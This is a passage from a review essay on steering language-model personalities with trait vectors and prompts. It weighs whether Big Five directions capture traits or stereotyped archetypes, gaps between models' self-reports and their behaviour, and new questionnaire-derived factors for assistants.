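The trait scores therefore interacted with the opponent's strategy, and statistical tests confirmed this in many conditions. In the equation, p is the trait score and q is the type of opponent. The interaction is between features of the prompt and the game, not between two vectors in the activations. A model could also behave this way by following the instruction sensibly. For example, a model told to play a kind person might still stop trusting an opponent who cheats.

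An earlier study, *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025), steered one player in the same game through its activations. According to *Effects of personality steering*, higher agreeableness and conscientiousness made that player more cooperative but also easier to exploit. So prompts and activation steering seem to affect cooperation in the same direction for agreeableness. Their effects differ more for conscientiousness, since the prompt for maximum conscientiousness made GPT-4o less cooperative. That could be because the studies used different models as much as because they used different methods.

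### Steering with two vectors at once

Zeng and colleagues came closest to testing interactions between vectors. They extracted persona vectors for 53 traits and classified each trait as "natural", "steerable" or "intractable". A trait was natural if the unsteered model already scored at least 70 out of 100 on it and steering added no more than 10 points. It was steerable if the model started below 70 and steering added at least 10 points. It was intractable if steering added too little or they could not get a usable vector.

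For the pairs, they used 19 general traits in Qwen3 8B. These included all of the Big Five as well as sycophancy, hallucination, evil, anger and sarcasm. Three of the 19 were natural and 16 were steerable. The researchers added every possible pair of vectors at layer 20, each at 2.5 times its normal strength, and compared each trait's score with its highest score when steered alone. In the table, a trait "weakens" if its score falls by more than 20 points:

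| Traits in the pair | Number of pairs | Both stay strong | One weakens, the other stays strong | Both weaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 |

Both traits in a pair weakened only when both were steerable, as with evil and sarcasm or evil and sycophancy. Zeng and colleagues conclude that natural traits act as anchors. This pattern may not hold more generally, because the 51 pairs with a natural trait all include at least one of the same three traits and come from a single model.

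The cosine similarity between two trait vectors didn't predict well whether both traits would stay strong. It averaged 0.13 for pairs in which both did, −0.02 for pairs in which one weakened and 0.24 for pairs in which both weakened. The last group had the most similar vectors on average, although one might expect similar vectors to help each other.

Steering too strongly might explain this. The sum of two vectors of equal length is 1.57 times as long as either one if their cosine is 0.24, but 1.40 times as long if it is −0.02. Each vector was already at the highest strength in the experiment, so adding similar vectors may have pushed the activations so far that the answers stopped making sense. Weaker steering or random vectors of the same length would help to test this. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not use random vectors as a control.

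Of the 171 pairs, 70 combine a Big Five trait with another trait, such as agreeableness with sycophancy. But the experiment doesn't estimate the interaction term b₃ for any of them. In the agreeableness example, it measures sycophancy with the sycophancy vector alone and with both vectors, but not with the agreeableness vector alone. Without that third condition, the agreeableness vector's own effect on sycophancy can look like an interaction between the two vectors.

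A second vector can appear to block a sycophancy vector even when the two don't interact in log-odds. Suppose a model's sycophancy rate is 5%, the sycophancy vector raises it to 90%, and adding a second vector brings it down to 40%. The fall from 90% to 40% is 2.6 in log-odds. If the second vector also lowers the log-odds by 2.6 when used alone, it takes the unsteered rate from 5% to 0.4%. Its effect in log-odds is then the same in both cases, but researchers could easily miss the drop from 5% to 0.4%.

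None of these studies estimates the interaction between a Big Five vector and the vector for another behaviour. Zeng and colleagues already have the vectors to test this, but they would need to score sycophancy while steering only agreeableness, and do the same for the other pairs. They would also need to repeat each measurement, because one result per pair can't show how much of a difference is due to chance.

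## Do the directions capture traits or stereotyped characters?

When researchers steer a model towards extraversion, it might simply become more sociable, or it might play a loud party-goer. The party-goer is an archetype, a stock character who combines a trait with a way of talking, a set of values and several other traits. The model would score high on an extraversion test in either case. A direction that captures an archetype can steer a model quite well, but it changes more than the trait, and it will mislead researchers wherever the character's behaviour doesn't follow from the trait.

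The evidence so far suggests that many trait directions capture a good deal besides the trait, especially tone and social desirability. It doesn't show that they capture only stereotypes, and few researchers have designed experiments to separate traits from stereotypes.

### How a stock character gets into a vector

The directions may capture stereotyped characters because of the text used to build them. Frising and Balcells used fictional characters, Allbert and colleagues used descriptions of trait adjectives, and Blas and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 8B to portray a person who was, for example, "neurotic" or "not neurotic". Llama generated 35,000 short texts for each of the two, and the researchers kept 500 fluent and distinct ones, which they used to build vectors for all 14 models. No real person with a high neuroticism score took part, so the texts contain whatever Llama associates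 with neurotic people.

Averaging removes features that are equally common on both sides, but it keeps every feature that is more common on one. Suppose that each feature below adds its own arrow of length 1 to the activation, that the arrows are all at right angles, and that the texts have the features in these invented proportions:

| Feature | Extraverted texts | Introverted texts | Difference |
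|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys company | 100% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Loud, jokey tone | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Careless about details | 60% | 30% | 0.3 |
| Mentions a dog | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The mean-difference vector is then 1.0 × company + 0.6 × tone + 0.3 × carelessness. Collecting more texts of the same kind would make the 0.6 and the 0.3 more precise but wouldn't reduce them. The cosine between this vector and the pure "enjoys company" arrow is 1/√(1 + 0.36 + 0.09) = 0.83, so the vector would look like a good extraversion direction.

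Strong steering makes even the small components of a direction matter. In an openness experiment on Gemma 3 12B, Blas and colleagues shifted the activations by up to four times the distance between the high-trait and low-trait averages. In this example, the same shift would add 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 units of carelessness, more than the whole difference between a careful text and a careless one.

*CoMPosT* (2023), a study of people simulated by language models, defines a caricature as a simulation that exaggerates someone's defining characteristics to make them easier to identify. Strong steering could easily produce a caricature. Zhang and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a mean-difference vector for neuroticism made a model repeat endlessly that it felt stuck and didn't know what to do.

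Trait directions are particularly likely to partly reflect social desirability, because most people would rather be kind, organised, outgoing, curious and calm than the opposite. Researchers' instructions can make this worse. For example, one pair of instructions in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) contrasts narcissism with modesty and altruism. The resulting direction might separate narcissists from other people, but it might equally separate selfish characters from generous ones, or bad characters from good ones.

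### Do the socially approved traits move together?

Bhandari and colleagues found that steering Llama 3 8B towards openness also made it more agreeable, conscientious and extraverted, and less neurotic. They interpret this as movement along "a broader social axis". Steering the other traits had similar side effects. With all five directions at right angles to each other, 18 of the 20 side effects they measured fit a "good person" pattern, in which neuroticism falls when the other four traits rise. The two exceptions both involve extraversion and conscientiousness.

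This pattern could arise because the vectors contain a general "good person" component, or because the judge model rates likeable answers favourably on every trait. The traits also correlate in roughly this way in people, so some of the pattern may accurately reflect human personality.

The results from Blas and colleagues don't fit a single good-person direction. Such a direction should move neuroticism and conscientiousness opposite ways and raise extraversion and openness together, but few of their models showed either pattern consistently.

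*From Representations to Behaviors* gives another reason to doubt that everything reduces to good and bad. It reports these scores, from 0 to 1, for a model steered with a single neuroticism feature:

| Ability | Neuroticism lowered | No steering | Neuroticism raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility management | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Rule-following | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Capacity for consistency | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
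| Capacity for social warmth | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Ethical competence | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

A "bad person" feature should have lowered all five. This one made the model less responsible and less consistent, but slightly warmer and better on ethics, though those two gains are small enough to be noise. The model also became more creative, and someone who is creative, warm, worried and unreliable sounds like a troubled artist. So these results count against a direction that only tracks desirability, but they are compatible with an archetype.

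Desirability may involve more than one direction. Geng and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on their 385 trait vectors and found two large components. The first explained 37% of the variance and separated knowledgeable, diligent and precise characters from ignorant, lazy and vague ones. The second explained 22% and separated warm and forgiving characters from cold and vengeful ones. Geng and colleagues point out that in 1968 Rosenberg and colleagues found the same two dimensions in people's impressions of one another, and described them as intellectual and social good–bad axes. A clever villain is intellectually good but socially bad, so removing one kind of desirability from a trait vector could leave the other in place.

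This also changes what the close match between the model's vectors and human ratings means. As Geng and colleagues say, the ratings measure shared impressions of characters, not the characters' true dispositions. The match stayed high, at 0.71, when they left out comparisons between traits that people treat as nearly interchangeable, so synonyms don't fully explain it. But the match shows that the model has learned which traits people expect to find together, which is much the same as learning a set of archetypes.

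### The assistant and other characters

A chatbot already plays a character before anyone steers it. *The Assistant Axis* compares that character with 275 roles, from "consultant" to "ghost", played by Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each role has a vector computed from the model's replies. In all three models, the largest component of these vectors ran from fantastical or theatrical characters to roles that resemble an assistant, such as evaluators and reviewers. The ordinary assistant was near the assistant-like end of this component and somewhere in the middle of the other large ones.

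Repeating the analysis with traits instead of roles gave a largest component with "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" at one end and "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter" at the other. A specific version of the archetype objection is therefore that a vector separating conscientious replies from careless ones might mostly capture whether the model is behaving as its usual assistant character. Steering far away from the assistant often made the models' replies mystical and theatrical, which a judge could mistake for high openness. A researcher could check this by removing the part of a trait vector that lies along the assistant direction and testing whether the rest still steers the trait.

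These characters seem to come mainly from the text a model learns from rather than its later chatbot training, because the components were nearly identical in Gemma with and without that training. The models could also represent more than one or two stock characters, since 70% of the differences between roles spanned between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model.

Geng and colleagues found direct evidence that trait directions can respond to how someone talks. When they tested the directions on characters' dialogue, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.33 across all 385 traits. On the best-matched traits, about 7% of characters had profiles that contradicted the ratings, and they attribute all of these failures to characters whose speech differs from their personality. Aladdin's clever talk made him look studious and disciplined, although people see him as a spontaneous layabout.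 Little John's blunt lines made him look cold. The directions tracked how characters talk, which usually gave a reasonable answer because most characters' speech matches their personality.

### Self-descriptions change more easily than behaviour

If steering or prompting gave a model a trait, its behaviour should change along with its description of itself. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested this link with prompts. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a Big Five questionnaire and a questionnaire about self-regulation. The models also did tasks that psychologists have connected with personality in people:

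- a card game that measures risk-taking, in which good cards earn points and bad ones cost points
- a word-association test of social bias
- factual questions that measure honesty by comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy, and with its confidence when it looks at the answer again
- moral dilemmas that measure sycophancy by whether the model changes its answer when a user disagrees

Each test was run 27 times per model, with three repetitions for every combination of three neutral system prompts and three temperatures. About 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Among individual models, only the largest Qwen model matched the human directions clearly more often than chance, at 82%.

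The results for single models are a weak test of whether traits guide behaviour. Without personas, a model's scores vary only a little, as they did when GPT-4 was given one questionnaire 400 times, so there are hardly any personality differences for its behaviour to reflect.

Han and colleagues' second experiment avoids this problem. They told the models to be agreeable and measured agreeableness and sycophancy, then told them to be self-regulated and measured self-regulation and risk-taking. The personas strongly changed the self-reported traits but had little or no consistent effect on sycophancy or risk-taking.

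Han and colleagues used the scores to predict whether a model had received the persona, so their coefficients measure how well each score identifies the persona, not how much the persona changes the score. In their main example, the coefficient for self-reported agreeableness is 3.95, which means that a score one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds that the model had the agreeable persona by e^3.95, or about 52. The coefficient for sycophancy is 0.03, so a higher score hardly changes the odds. A noisy behavioural test would get a small coefficient even if the persona did change the average score, although a large change would probably still have shown up.

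*Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found that models' questionnaire answers differed from their choices in concrete scenarios. Across 20 behavioural patterns, including organisation, financial risk and modesty, the average difference was 22.7 percentage points. The largest, 47.5 points, was for acting rashly when upset, where models often described themselves as more impulsive than they were in the scenarios.

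Other experiments did find that personas change behaviour. In the study by Shah and colleagues, more agreeable characters were more sycophantic in nine of 13 models, and prompts for very low agreeableness stopped GPT-4o and GPT-5 from cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. So the gap depends on the task. Han and colleagues counted a model as sycophantic only if it abandoned an answer it had already given, and a persona may influence that less easily than a first reply.

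A gap between self-description and behaviour is also hard to explain if the model is playing an archetype. A model that fully played an agreeable pushover would give in to the user as well as claim to be agreeable. If the persona changes only the questionnaire answers, the model may be doing something shallower than playing a character, such as agreeing with statements that resemble its instructions. A higher questionnaire score is therefore poor evidence that a steering vector captures either a trait or an archetype.

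### What the replies establish

The directions work on new material, so they must contain more than the phrases they came from. Those from Frising and Balcells sorted adjectives that were not in the training text, and the vectors from Blas and colleagues changed what models said they would do in unfamiliar situations. But these results don't show that the directions capture traits rather than stereotyped characters, because a stereotype would also carry over to new material. A model playing a party-goer would associate "gregarious" with the character and predict what the character would do at a wedding.

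Gradual effects of steering are harder to explain if a model plays a character either fully or not at all. In nearly half of the cases Blas and colleagues tested, the trait score changed almost linearly with steering strength. But each score is an average over many situations, so a 3 out of 5 could come from mildly sociable answers throughout, or from answering like a party-goer in half of the situations and like a recluse in the other half. Looking at the individual answers at medium steering strength would show which it is.

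Models may be least reliable at simulating characters with moderate trait levels. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), which had models play students with different ADHD profiles, hypothesizes that partial profiles may be the hardest to simulate reliably. This may not apply to the Big Five, but if it does, it would matter a great deal because most people are near the middle of each trait.

Another reply is that traits and bundles may not be distinct. Psychologists found extraversion by observing which answers go together, without first identifying a single inner cause. If a human trait is a summary of varied behaviour, a direction that summarises how extraverts talk and act may be what a trait direction should be.

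This is a good reply as long as the model's bundle resembles the human one. It doesn't seem to for extraversion and conscientiousness. The two traits have a slight positive correlation in people, but GPT-4's invented extraverts were less conscientious than its introverts, and steering Llama towards extraversion slightly lowered its conscientiousness score. We would expect this negative relationship if the models had learned a stereotype of the unreliable party-goer rather than a summary of how real people behave. However, this is only one pair of traits, and a language model supplied the scores in the steering experiment.

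*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) reports that simulated populations come closer to human personality distributions as the descriptions of their members become more detailed and realistic. Directions built from detailed accounts of real people might therefore be less stereotyped than those built from a single adjective.

### How a vector can work and still be the wrong variable

Suppose a doctor wants to know whether more sleep improves exam marks, and gives students a pill that makes them sleep longer and also calms their nerves. The pill raises their marks, but the doctor can't tell whether the extra sleep was responsible.

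Adding a vector that captures a stereotyped character changes what the model does, and the change may be large, smooth and repeatable. But this doesn't show that the trait in the vector's name caused the change. If steering towards extraversion made a model more sycophantic, the cause could be sociability or the gushing tone that came with it.

Whether a vector captures extraversion or a stereotyped party-goer matters in practice. A company that wants a more sociable sales assistant might steer it towards extraversion and test it on small talk, where both kinds of vector produce the same replies. If the vector also makes the assistant careless, the company may find out only when the assistant fills in an order.

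### Tests that would tell them apart

A useful test needs a situation in which the two accounts predict different results:

| Test | If the direction captures the trait | If it captures an archetype |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast pairs matched for desirability | The trait still changes when both options are equally attractive | The effect shrinks sharply |
| Text by people with measured traits | Directions from this text resemble those from role-play | The two differ, and the role-play direction favours people who sound like the stereotype |
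| Transfer across facets | Other facets change roughly as they go together in people | Changes follow the character, with some facets missing and unrelated habits included |
| Selective expression | Large changes where the trait matters, small ones elsewhere | The character's tone and tastes appear everywhere |
| Comparison with a "good person" direction | The trait effect survives when researchers remove that direction | The good-person direction has much the same effect |

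Matching for desirability is simple in principle. "Sociable" and "attention-seeking" both describe extraverts, one kindly and one unkindly, and "reflective" and "withdrawn" do the same for introverts. A researcher can compute the direction as

(sociable + attention-seeking) − (reflective + withdrawn)

Each side now has one flattering and one unflattering description, so desirability should largely cancel out and extraversion should remain.

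Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, applied this idea to questionnaires. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the desirability of 98 Big Five statements from 1 to 9, then formed 30 pairs of statements about different traits, with an average desirability gap of 0.03. Nine models played 50 personas with known trait levels. Each persona rated the statements one at a time and also chose between the paired ones, once honestly and once trying to make the best possible impression.

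When the personas rated single statements, the instruction to impress shifted all 45 trait scores (five traits in nine models) towards the good-person pattern. With matched pairs, only 4 of the 45 shifts were statistically significant. The matched version usually recovered the assigned trait levels somewhat less accurately, but it collected only half as many answers.

Models may give socially desirable answers even without an instruction to do so. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) found that GPT-4's neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02, more than one standard deviation of human scores, when the prompt contained 20 questions instead of one.

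Okada and colleagues used prompts, but the same questionnaire would also work for steered models. Each pair contains two statements that sound equally good, so a vector that captures only desirability would barely change the model's choices. A real agreeableness vector should make the model prefer the more agreeable statement.

Liu and colleagues steered models using scenarios in which both options are sensible, though conscientiousness is the only Big Five trait they covered. They wrote 3,200 of these scenarios. One contrast for organisation is between starting with a loose arrangement that can change and setting up fixed categories first. Their directions changed the choices of several Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in scenarios not used to build the directions. This is some of the best evidence that a direction can affect a trait-related choice without relying on one option being nicer.

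Even when matching removes obvious differences in desirability, a direction can still capture a style of responding. Liu and colleagues built one set of directions from the models' final responses and another from short rationales that explained why each option was attractive. The response-based directions were more likely to bring in unrelated behaviour, such as dismissiveness and low engagement.

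To test whether role-play distorts the directions, a researcher could compute a direction from writing by people who had filled in a personality questionnaire and compare it with one from a model's portrayal of "an extraverted person". Banayeeanzade and colleagues made a related check by scoring steered text with a classifier trained to infer traits from human-written essays. However, this kind of classifier measures style and can't show whether the model would act like an extravert. The directions that Bhandari and colleagues used also have some connection to real people, because the creators of their training data describe it as grounded in human writing.

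A researcher could test transfer across facets by building an extraversion direction only from statements about friendliness and then measuring gregariousness and assertiveness. In people, gregariousness goes closely with friendliness, but assertiveness is more closely tied to conscientiousness, so a good trait direction should raise gregariousness a lot and assertiveness less. A direction that captures a stereotyped party-goer could also raise other facets, since the party-goer is both friendly and gregarious, so the test also has to include things outside the trait, such as punctuality or taste in music. Most steering studies report average trait scores, which can't show these differences. Liu and colleagues have separate scenarios for organisation, productiveness and responsibility, which could be used to run the same test on conscientiousness.

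The best evidence on whether models express a trait only where it is relevant comes from prompts about attitudes to risk and time. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told models that a user either liked or avoided risk, then asked which of two otherwise identical phone cases the user would choose, "vivid tangerine" or "muted pewter". The answer often changed with the user's attitude to risk, even when the prompt stated that the user had no colour preference.

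Ren and colleagues counted a choice as shifted if its probability changed by more than 15 percentage points. When the prompt explicitly said the user had no preference, choices shifted in 38% to 76% of 477 test scenarios, depending on the model. When the prompt gave the user a definite preference, choices shifted in at most 3.6%. Choices could shift even when the model could correctly report that the user had no preference.

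Part of this may come from matching bold people with bold colours. When choosing between equally saturated reds and blues, two models hardly shifted, but two others still shifted on more than four-fifths of the items. Attitudes to time also affected choices between horizontal and vertical layouts, which have no obvious bold option.

The archetype account predicts these results, which suggest that the bundled traits are hard to separate. Ren and colleagues blocked the models' attention to the persona while the models compared the options. The unwanted shifts fell by 72% to 88%, but the persona also had less effect on the risk choices it was supposed to change.

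Repeating the experiment with a Big Five vector would need one more control. Steering usually adds the same vector to every token, whatever the topic, so some spillover could come from the method rather than the vector's content. Comparing the vector with a random one of the same length would help. Comparing it with a prompt would also help, because prompting can cause spillover too. A smaller Llama model playing Tony Soprano sounded irritable even when talking about the primary colours.

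None of the steering studies discussed here compares its trait vectors with a good-person direction. A researcher could find such a direction by having a model portray good and bad people, without mentioning any Big Five trait, and computing the mean difference in activations. Adding this vector alone would show how much of the agreeableness vector's effect it reproduces. Separate directions for kindness and competence would make sense, given the two axes that Geng and colleagues found.

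The effect of removing a good-person direction from a trait direction would be easier to interpret for extraversion than for agreeableness. Kindness is part of agreeableness, so the removal would also take away some of the trait. If the cosine between the two directions were 0.8, the remaining vector would have only √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6 of the original length. A weaker effect would then be unsurprising whether the original direction captured the trait or a stereotyped character, and the researcher would have to scale the remaining vector back up before comparing it with the original.

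## Are the Big Five the right axes for a language model?

The Big Five summarise how people differ. Language models may differ from each other mainly in other ways, such as how often they add disclaimers or refuse borderline requests, and a single model may vary between conversations in still other ways. Two research projects in 2026 looked for such differences without starting from human traits. One found five factors and the other found four, and neither set closely resembles the Big Five.

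The new factors aren't necessarily better than the Big Five. They come from questionnaires that models filled in, and in one of the two projects the answers barely matched what the models did. The Big Five have better-tested questionnaires, and part of their structure also appears in how language models represent trait words.

### The axes depend on what is being compared

Factor analysis only detects differences between respondents, so the main factors in a sample of people need not be the main ones in a sample of chatbots.

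Most work on trait directions compares the characters a model plays, and human traits are a natural choice for this because the characters are modelled on people. But a developer may want to know how a new model differs from the old one, or why the same model is helpful in one conversation and evasive in another.

The patterns in these comparisons can even be opposites. Suppose two models have these scores (the numbers are invented):

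| | Reply length | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, first conversation | 1 | 3 |
| Model A, second conversation | 3 | 1 |
| Model B, first conversation | 5 | 7 |
| Model B, second conversation | 7 | 5 |

Model A averages 2 on both reply length and caution, and model B averages 6 on both, so the model with longer replies is also more cautious. Within each model, though, the conversation with longer replies is less cautious. An axis that describes the difference between the models would misdescribe the differences within each model.

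### A questionnaire written for language models

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) introduced 300 questionnaire items about things that human questionnaires don't cover, such as refusing harmless requests. 240 of the items were statements to rate from 1 to 5, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". The other 60 described a situation and offered four possible replies. The 25 models came from 17 developers and included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

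Contreras ran a factor analysis on the 240 statements, using the first 15 runs. A statement stayed in the questionnaire if it loaded at least .40 on one factor and less than .30 on the others, which left 100:

| Factor | What a high-scoring model claims to do | Statements kept | Share of variance in all 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user, structures its answers, engages | 29 | 8.0% |
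| Deference | Stays within the request, withholds judgement | 26 | 7.8% |
| Guardedness | Refuses ambiguous requests, acts cautiously | 16 | 5.5% |
| Boldness | Gives original, confident, opinionated answers | 10 | 5.0% |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers of more help | 19 | 4.9% |

Together the five factors account for 31.2% of the variance. A standard statistical rule suggested 19 factors, which Contreras considered too many, and the final choice was among solutions with five to nine. The procedure couldn't have produced three or four factors, so the match with the number in the Big Five isn't meaningful.

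To see whether the factors replicated, Contreras repeated the analysis on the other 15 runs and compared the loadings with Tucker's congruence coefficient:

φ = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the loadings of statement i in the two analyses, so φ is the cosine between two lists of loadings. Researchers usually treat two factors as the same if φ is at least .95. For all five factors, φ was at least .957.

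However, both halves of the data came from the same 25 models, whose average answers hardly changed between runs. The high congruence shows that the answers are stable, but not that 25 other models would produce the same factors. When Contreras left out one developer's models at a time, at least 90 of the 100 statements stayed on their original factor each time, but the congruence for verbosity fell to .611 without OpenAI's four models. Contreras doesn't claim that the five factors would hold for a different set of models.

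With a sample of 25 models, some statements will also correlate strongly by chance. The correlation between two unrelated statements would have a standard deviation of about 0.2, and 240 statements form 28,680 pairs. Keeping the statements that correlate best then inflates the internal consistency, which was at least .93 for every factor. Contreras recalculated it from the later runs and got nearly the same values, but chance correlations among these 25 models would appear in those runs too.

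The five-factor model also fits the data poorly overall. It scored .646 when statements could load on several factors and .528 when each had to belong to only one, on an index where values above roughly .90 count as acceptable. Contreras notes that this index tends to fall as the number of items rises, and a 30-item version reached .813. The model often fails the stricter version of this test on human answers to Big Five questionnaires too, so this weakness of the new questionnaire is not unusual.

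### Are the new factors the Big Five under other names?

The same models filled in a standard 44-item Big Five questionnaire. The largest of the 25 correlations between the two sets of scores was .53, between boldness and extraversion. Responsiveness correlated at −.47 with extraversion, and boldness at .45 with neuroticism. None of the 25 was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

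With only 25 models, a correlation would have to be about .59 to pass that test. The result is therefore weak evidence that the two sets are unrelated, and Contreras says the comparison has almost no power to judge individual pairs. The result does count against boldness and extraversion being the same trait. The 95% confidence interval around .53 runs from roughly .17 to .77, and two reliable measures of the same trait should correlate more strongly than that.

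Even the .53 could be partly an artefact. The models tended to agree with extraversion statements whichever way they were worded, so Contreras used only the positively keyed ones. The boldness scale also has few reverse-keyed statements, so a model that agreed with everything would score high on both scales.

### Self-description and behaviour

Contreras then tested whether the scores predict behaviour. Each model replied five times to 20 everyday prompts, which produced 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated 300 of them on the five factors, and three language models acted as judges and rated them all. These are the correlations across the 25 models:

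| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and LLM judges | People and LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |

People and LLM judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of .51. The models' self-descriptions correlated only .09 on average with the human ratings. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as much more guarded. Self-descriptions matched human ratings best on verbosity, although the confidence interval for that correlation includes zero, and self-described verbosity correlated only .12 with the number of words the models wrote.

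Han and colleagues found a similar gap with the Big Five, but it could have come from using a human questionnaire. Contreras asked about things that assistants actually do and still found a gap, which is good evidence that human vocabulary isn't the main cause. The gap also weakens the case for the new axes, because they summarise how models differ in what they claim about themselves, and the models' behaviour may differ in other ways. A factor analysis of the rated replies would be a more direct way to find those behavioural differences.

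The results also depended on the question format. The 60 items with a choice of replies covered the same topics as the rated statements, but the models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −.07.

The responsiveness result is also a warning for steering research, most of which relies on LLM judges. Self-reported responsiveness agreed much better with the judges than with people. A researcher who had checked the scale only against LLM judges would have concluded that it worked.

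### Four factors in one model's conversations

The researchers who trained LoRA adapters to raise and lower Big Five traits also looked for factors within a single model. Llama 3.1 8B had 2,500 conversations of 15 turns each with a simulated user, who had one of 25 personalities and followed one of 100 scripts. The researchers then added each item of a 72-item questionnaire to the end of every conversation, and the model chose between two answers. A factor analysis gave four factors:

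- tone
- initiative
- didacticism, or how much the model lectures
- epistemic caution, or how careful it is about claiming to know something

The factors had acceptable to good internal consistency, ranging from 0.72 to 0.87. They partly replicated with other models and when Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questionnaire instead.

These factors depend on the questions and the simulated users. A factor for greed could not appear if no question covered it or if no script gave the model anything to gain. Some of the variation may also come from the user. If rude users get curt replies, a tone factor partly measures who the model was talking to. Repeating each conversation with the same user and script would show how much variation remains when neither changes.

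An analysis of activations instead of answers would still depend on the researchers' choices. *The Assistant Axis* computes its trait components from 240 traits that researchers listed beforehand, and keeps only traits that the model could clearly express and suppress on instruction. A trait that nobody listed can't have a vector in that analysis.

The researchers then trained two adapters for initiative, the factor that accounted for the most variance. The adapter meant to raise initiative worked, but the one meant to lower it had a weaker and less specific effect. Both reduced epistemic caution. If caution simply rose or fell with initiative, the two adapters should have moved it in opposite directions. The training procedure is therefore a more likely cause, as it was for some of the Big Five adapters' effects.

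So researchers can train a model towards a factor found this way, but doing so also has side effects. The experiment changed the model's weights, and it is still unknown whether initiative has a direction in the activations that researchers could use for steering.

The two new sets of factors may overlap. Boldness and epistemic caution sound like opposites, and a didactic model is probably a verbose one. But one set describes differences between models and the other between one model's conversations, so factors with similar names may not be similar. Giving both questionnaires to the same models after the same conversations would help show whether the factors overlap.

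### Three of the five traits in a model's vocabulary

One practical argument for the Big Five is that psychologists have spent decades testing the questionnaires and linking the scores to health, work and relationships. A researcher who reports that a vector raises extraversion can use existing tests and compare the result with data from hundreds of thousands of people, but there is no such record for a trait like didacticism.

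Zeng and colleagues included the Big Five in their set of persona vectors because it is the dominant framework. They then added seven traits they thought it missed: angry, assertive, charismatic, hyperbolic, loquacious, sarcastic and somber. But psychologists already count assertiveness and talkativeness as parts of extraversion. For at least those two, the problem was that the Big Five are broad, and narrower facets could solve it without new axes.

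In *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, Cutler and Condon (2022) tested whether the Big Five also appear in a language model. They used DeBERTa, a Microsoft model trained to fill in missing words. They put each of 435 trait words into a sentence in which people close to a speaker describe the speaker's personality, with two gaps next to the trait word. DeBERTa represents each gap as a list of 1,024 numbers that reflects which words might fit, and Cutler and Condon averaged the two lists. Trait words that suggest similar words for the gaps, such as "kind" and "generous", get similar lists.

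They then ran a principal component analysis and compared it with one based on 899 sets of human ratings, in which people used the same words to describe themselves or someone they knew. The congruence was .89 for the first component and .79 for both the second and third. The components correspond roughly to agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness, in that order. Averaging over eight sentences raised the figures to .93, .83 and .81. Cutler and Condon count values from .85 to .94 as fair similarity, so only the first component clearly qualifies.

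Neuroticism and openness hardly appeared. The fourth component mixed the two, with words like "emotional" and "philosophical" at the same end. Only seven of the 435 words belonged mainly to the fifth component. With a list of nearly 18,000 trait words, the first three components reappeared, but the fourth and fifth changed.

This may reflect the Big Five's own weaknesses as much as DeBERTa's. When Cutler and Condon extracted only three components from the human ratings, these were almost identical to agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness. They also found that rotation, a standard step that redistributes variance among the components, made the other two traits look more prominent. They cite several studies, mostly outside Western cultures, in which exploratory methods did not find the Big Five in people.

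A later study, *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* (Suh, Moon and colleagues, 2024), did report all five. Suh and colleagues gave Llama and Mixtral models personal stories and asked for one adjective to describe each story's author. They recorded the log-probability of each of Goldberg's 100 trait words for each story, then applied singular-value decomposition to the resulting table of stories by adjectives. The top five components accounted for 74.3% of the variance, and Suh and colleagues matched them, in order, to extraversion, openness, agreeableness, neuroticism and conscientiousness.

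But GPT-4 had been told to express particular Big Five traits in the stories, so the analysis may largely have recovered those instructions. This could also explain why openness came second here when it was barely visible in DeBERTa. The study is better evidence that models can detect the traits in text. Suh and colleagues used the components alone, without any trait labels, to recover whether a story's author was meant to be high or low on a trait. They were right in 67% to 79% of cases, depending on the model, compared with about 50% for guessing. A regression trained on the labels reached 91% with the best model.

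Together, these studies support three of the five traits fairly well as a summary of how texts describe people, so the Big Five are a reasonable starting point for directions that control characters. The support is weaker for using them to describe how assistants differ, because those differences may have little to do with how writers describe people.

Two dimensions may describe even characters nearly as well as five. Geng and colleagues found two dominant components, warmth and competence, in their 385 trait vectors. They see the two-dimensional and five-dimensional schemes as compatible descriptions at different levels of detail.

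### HEXACO and the missing honesty trait

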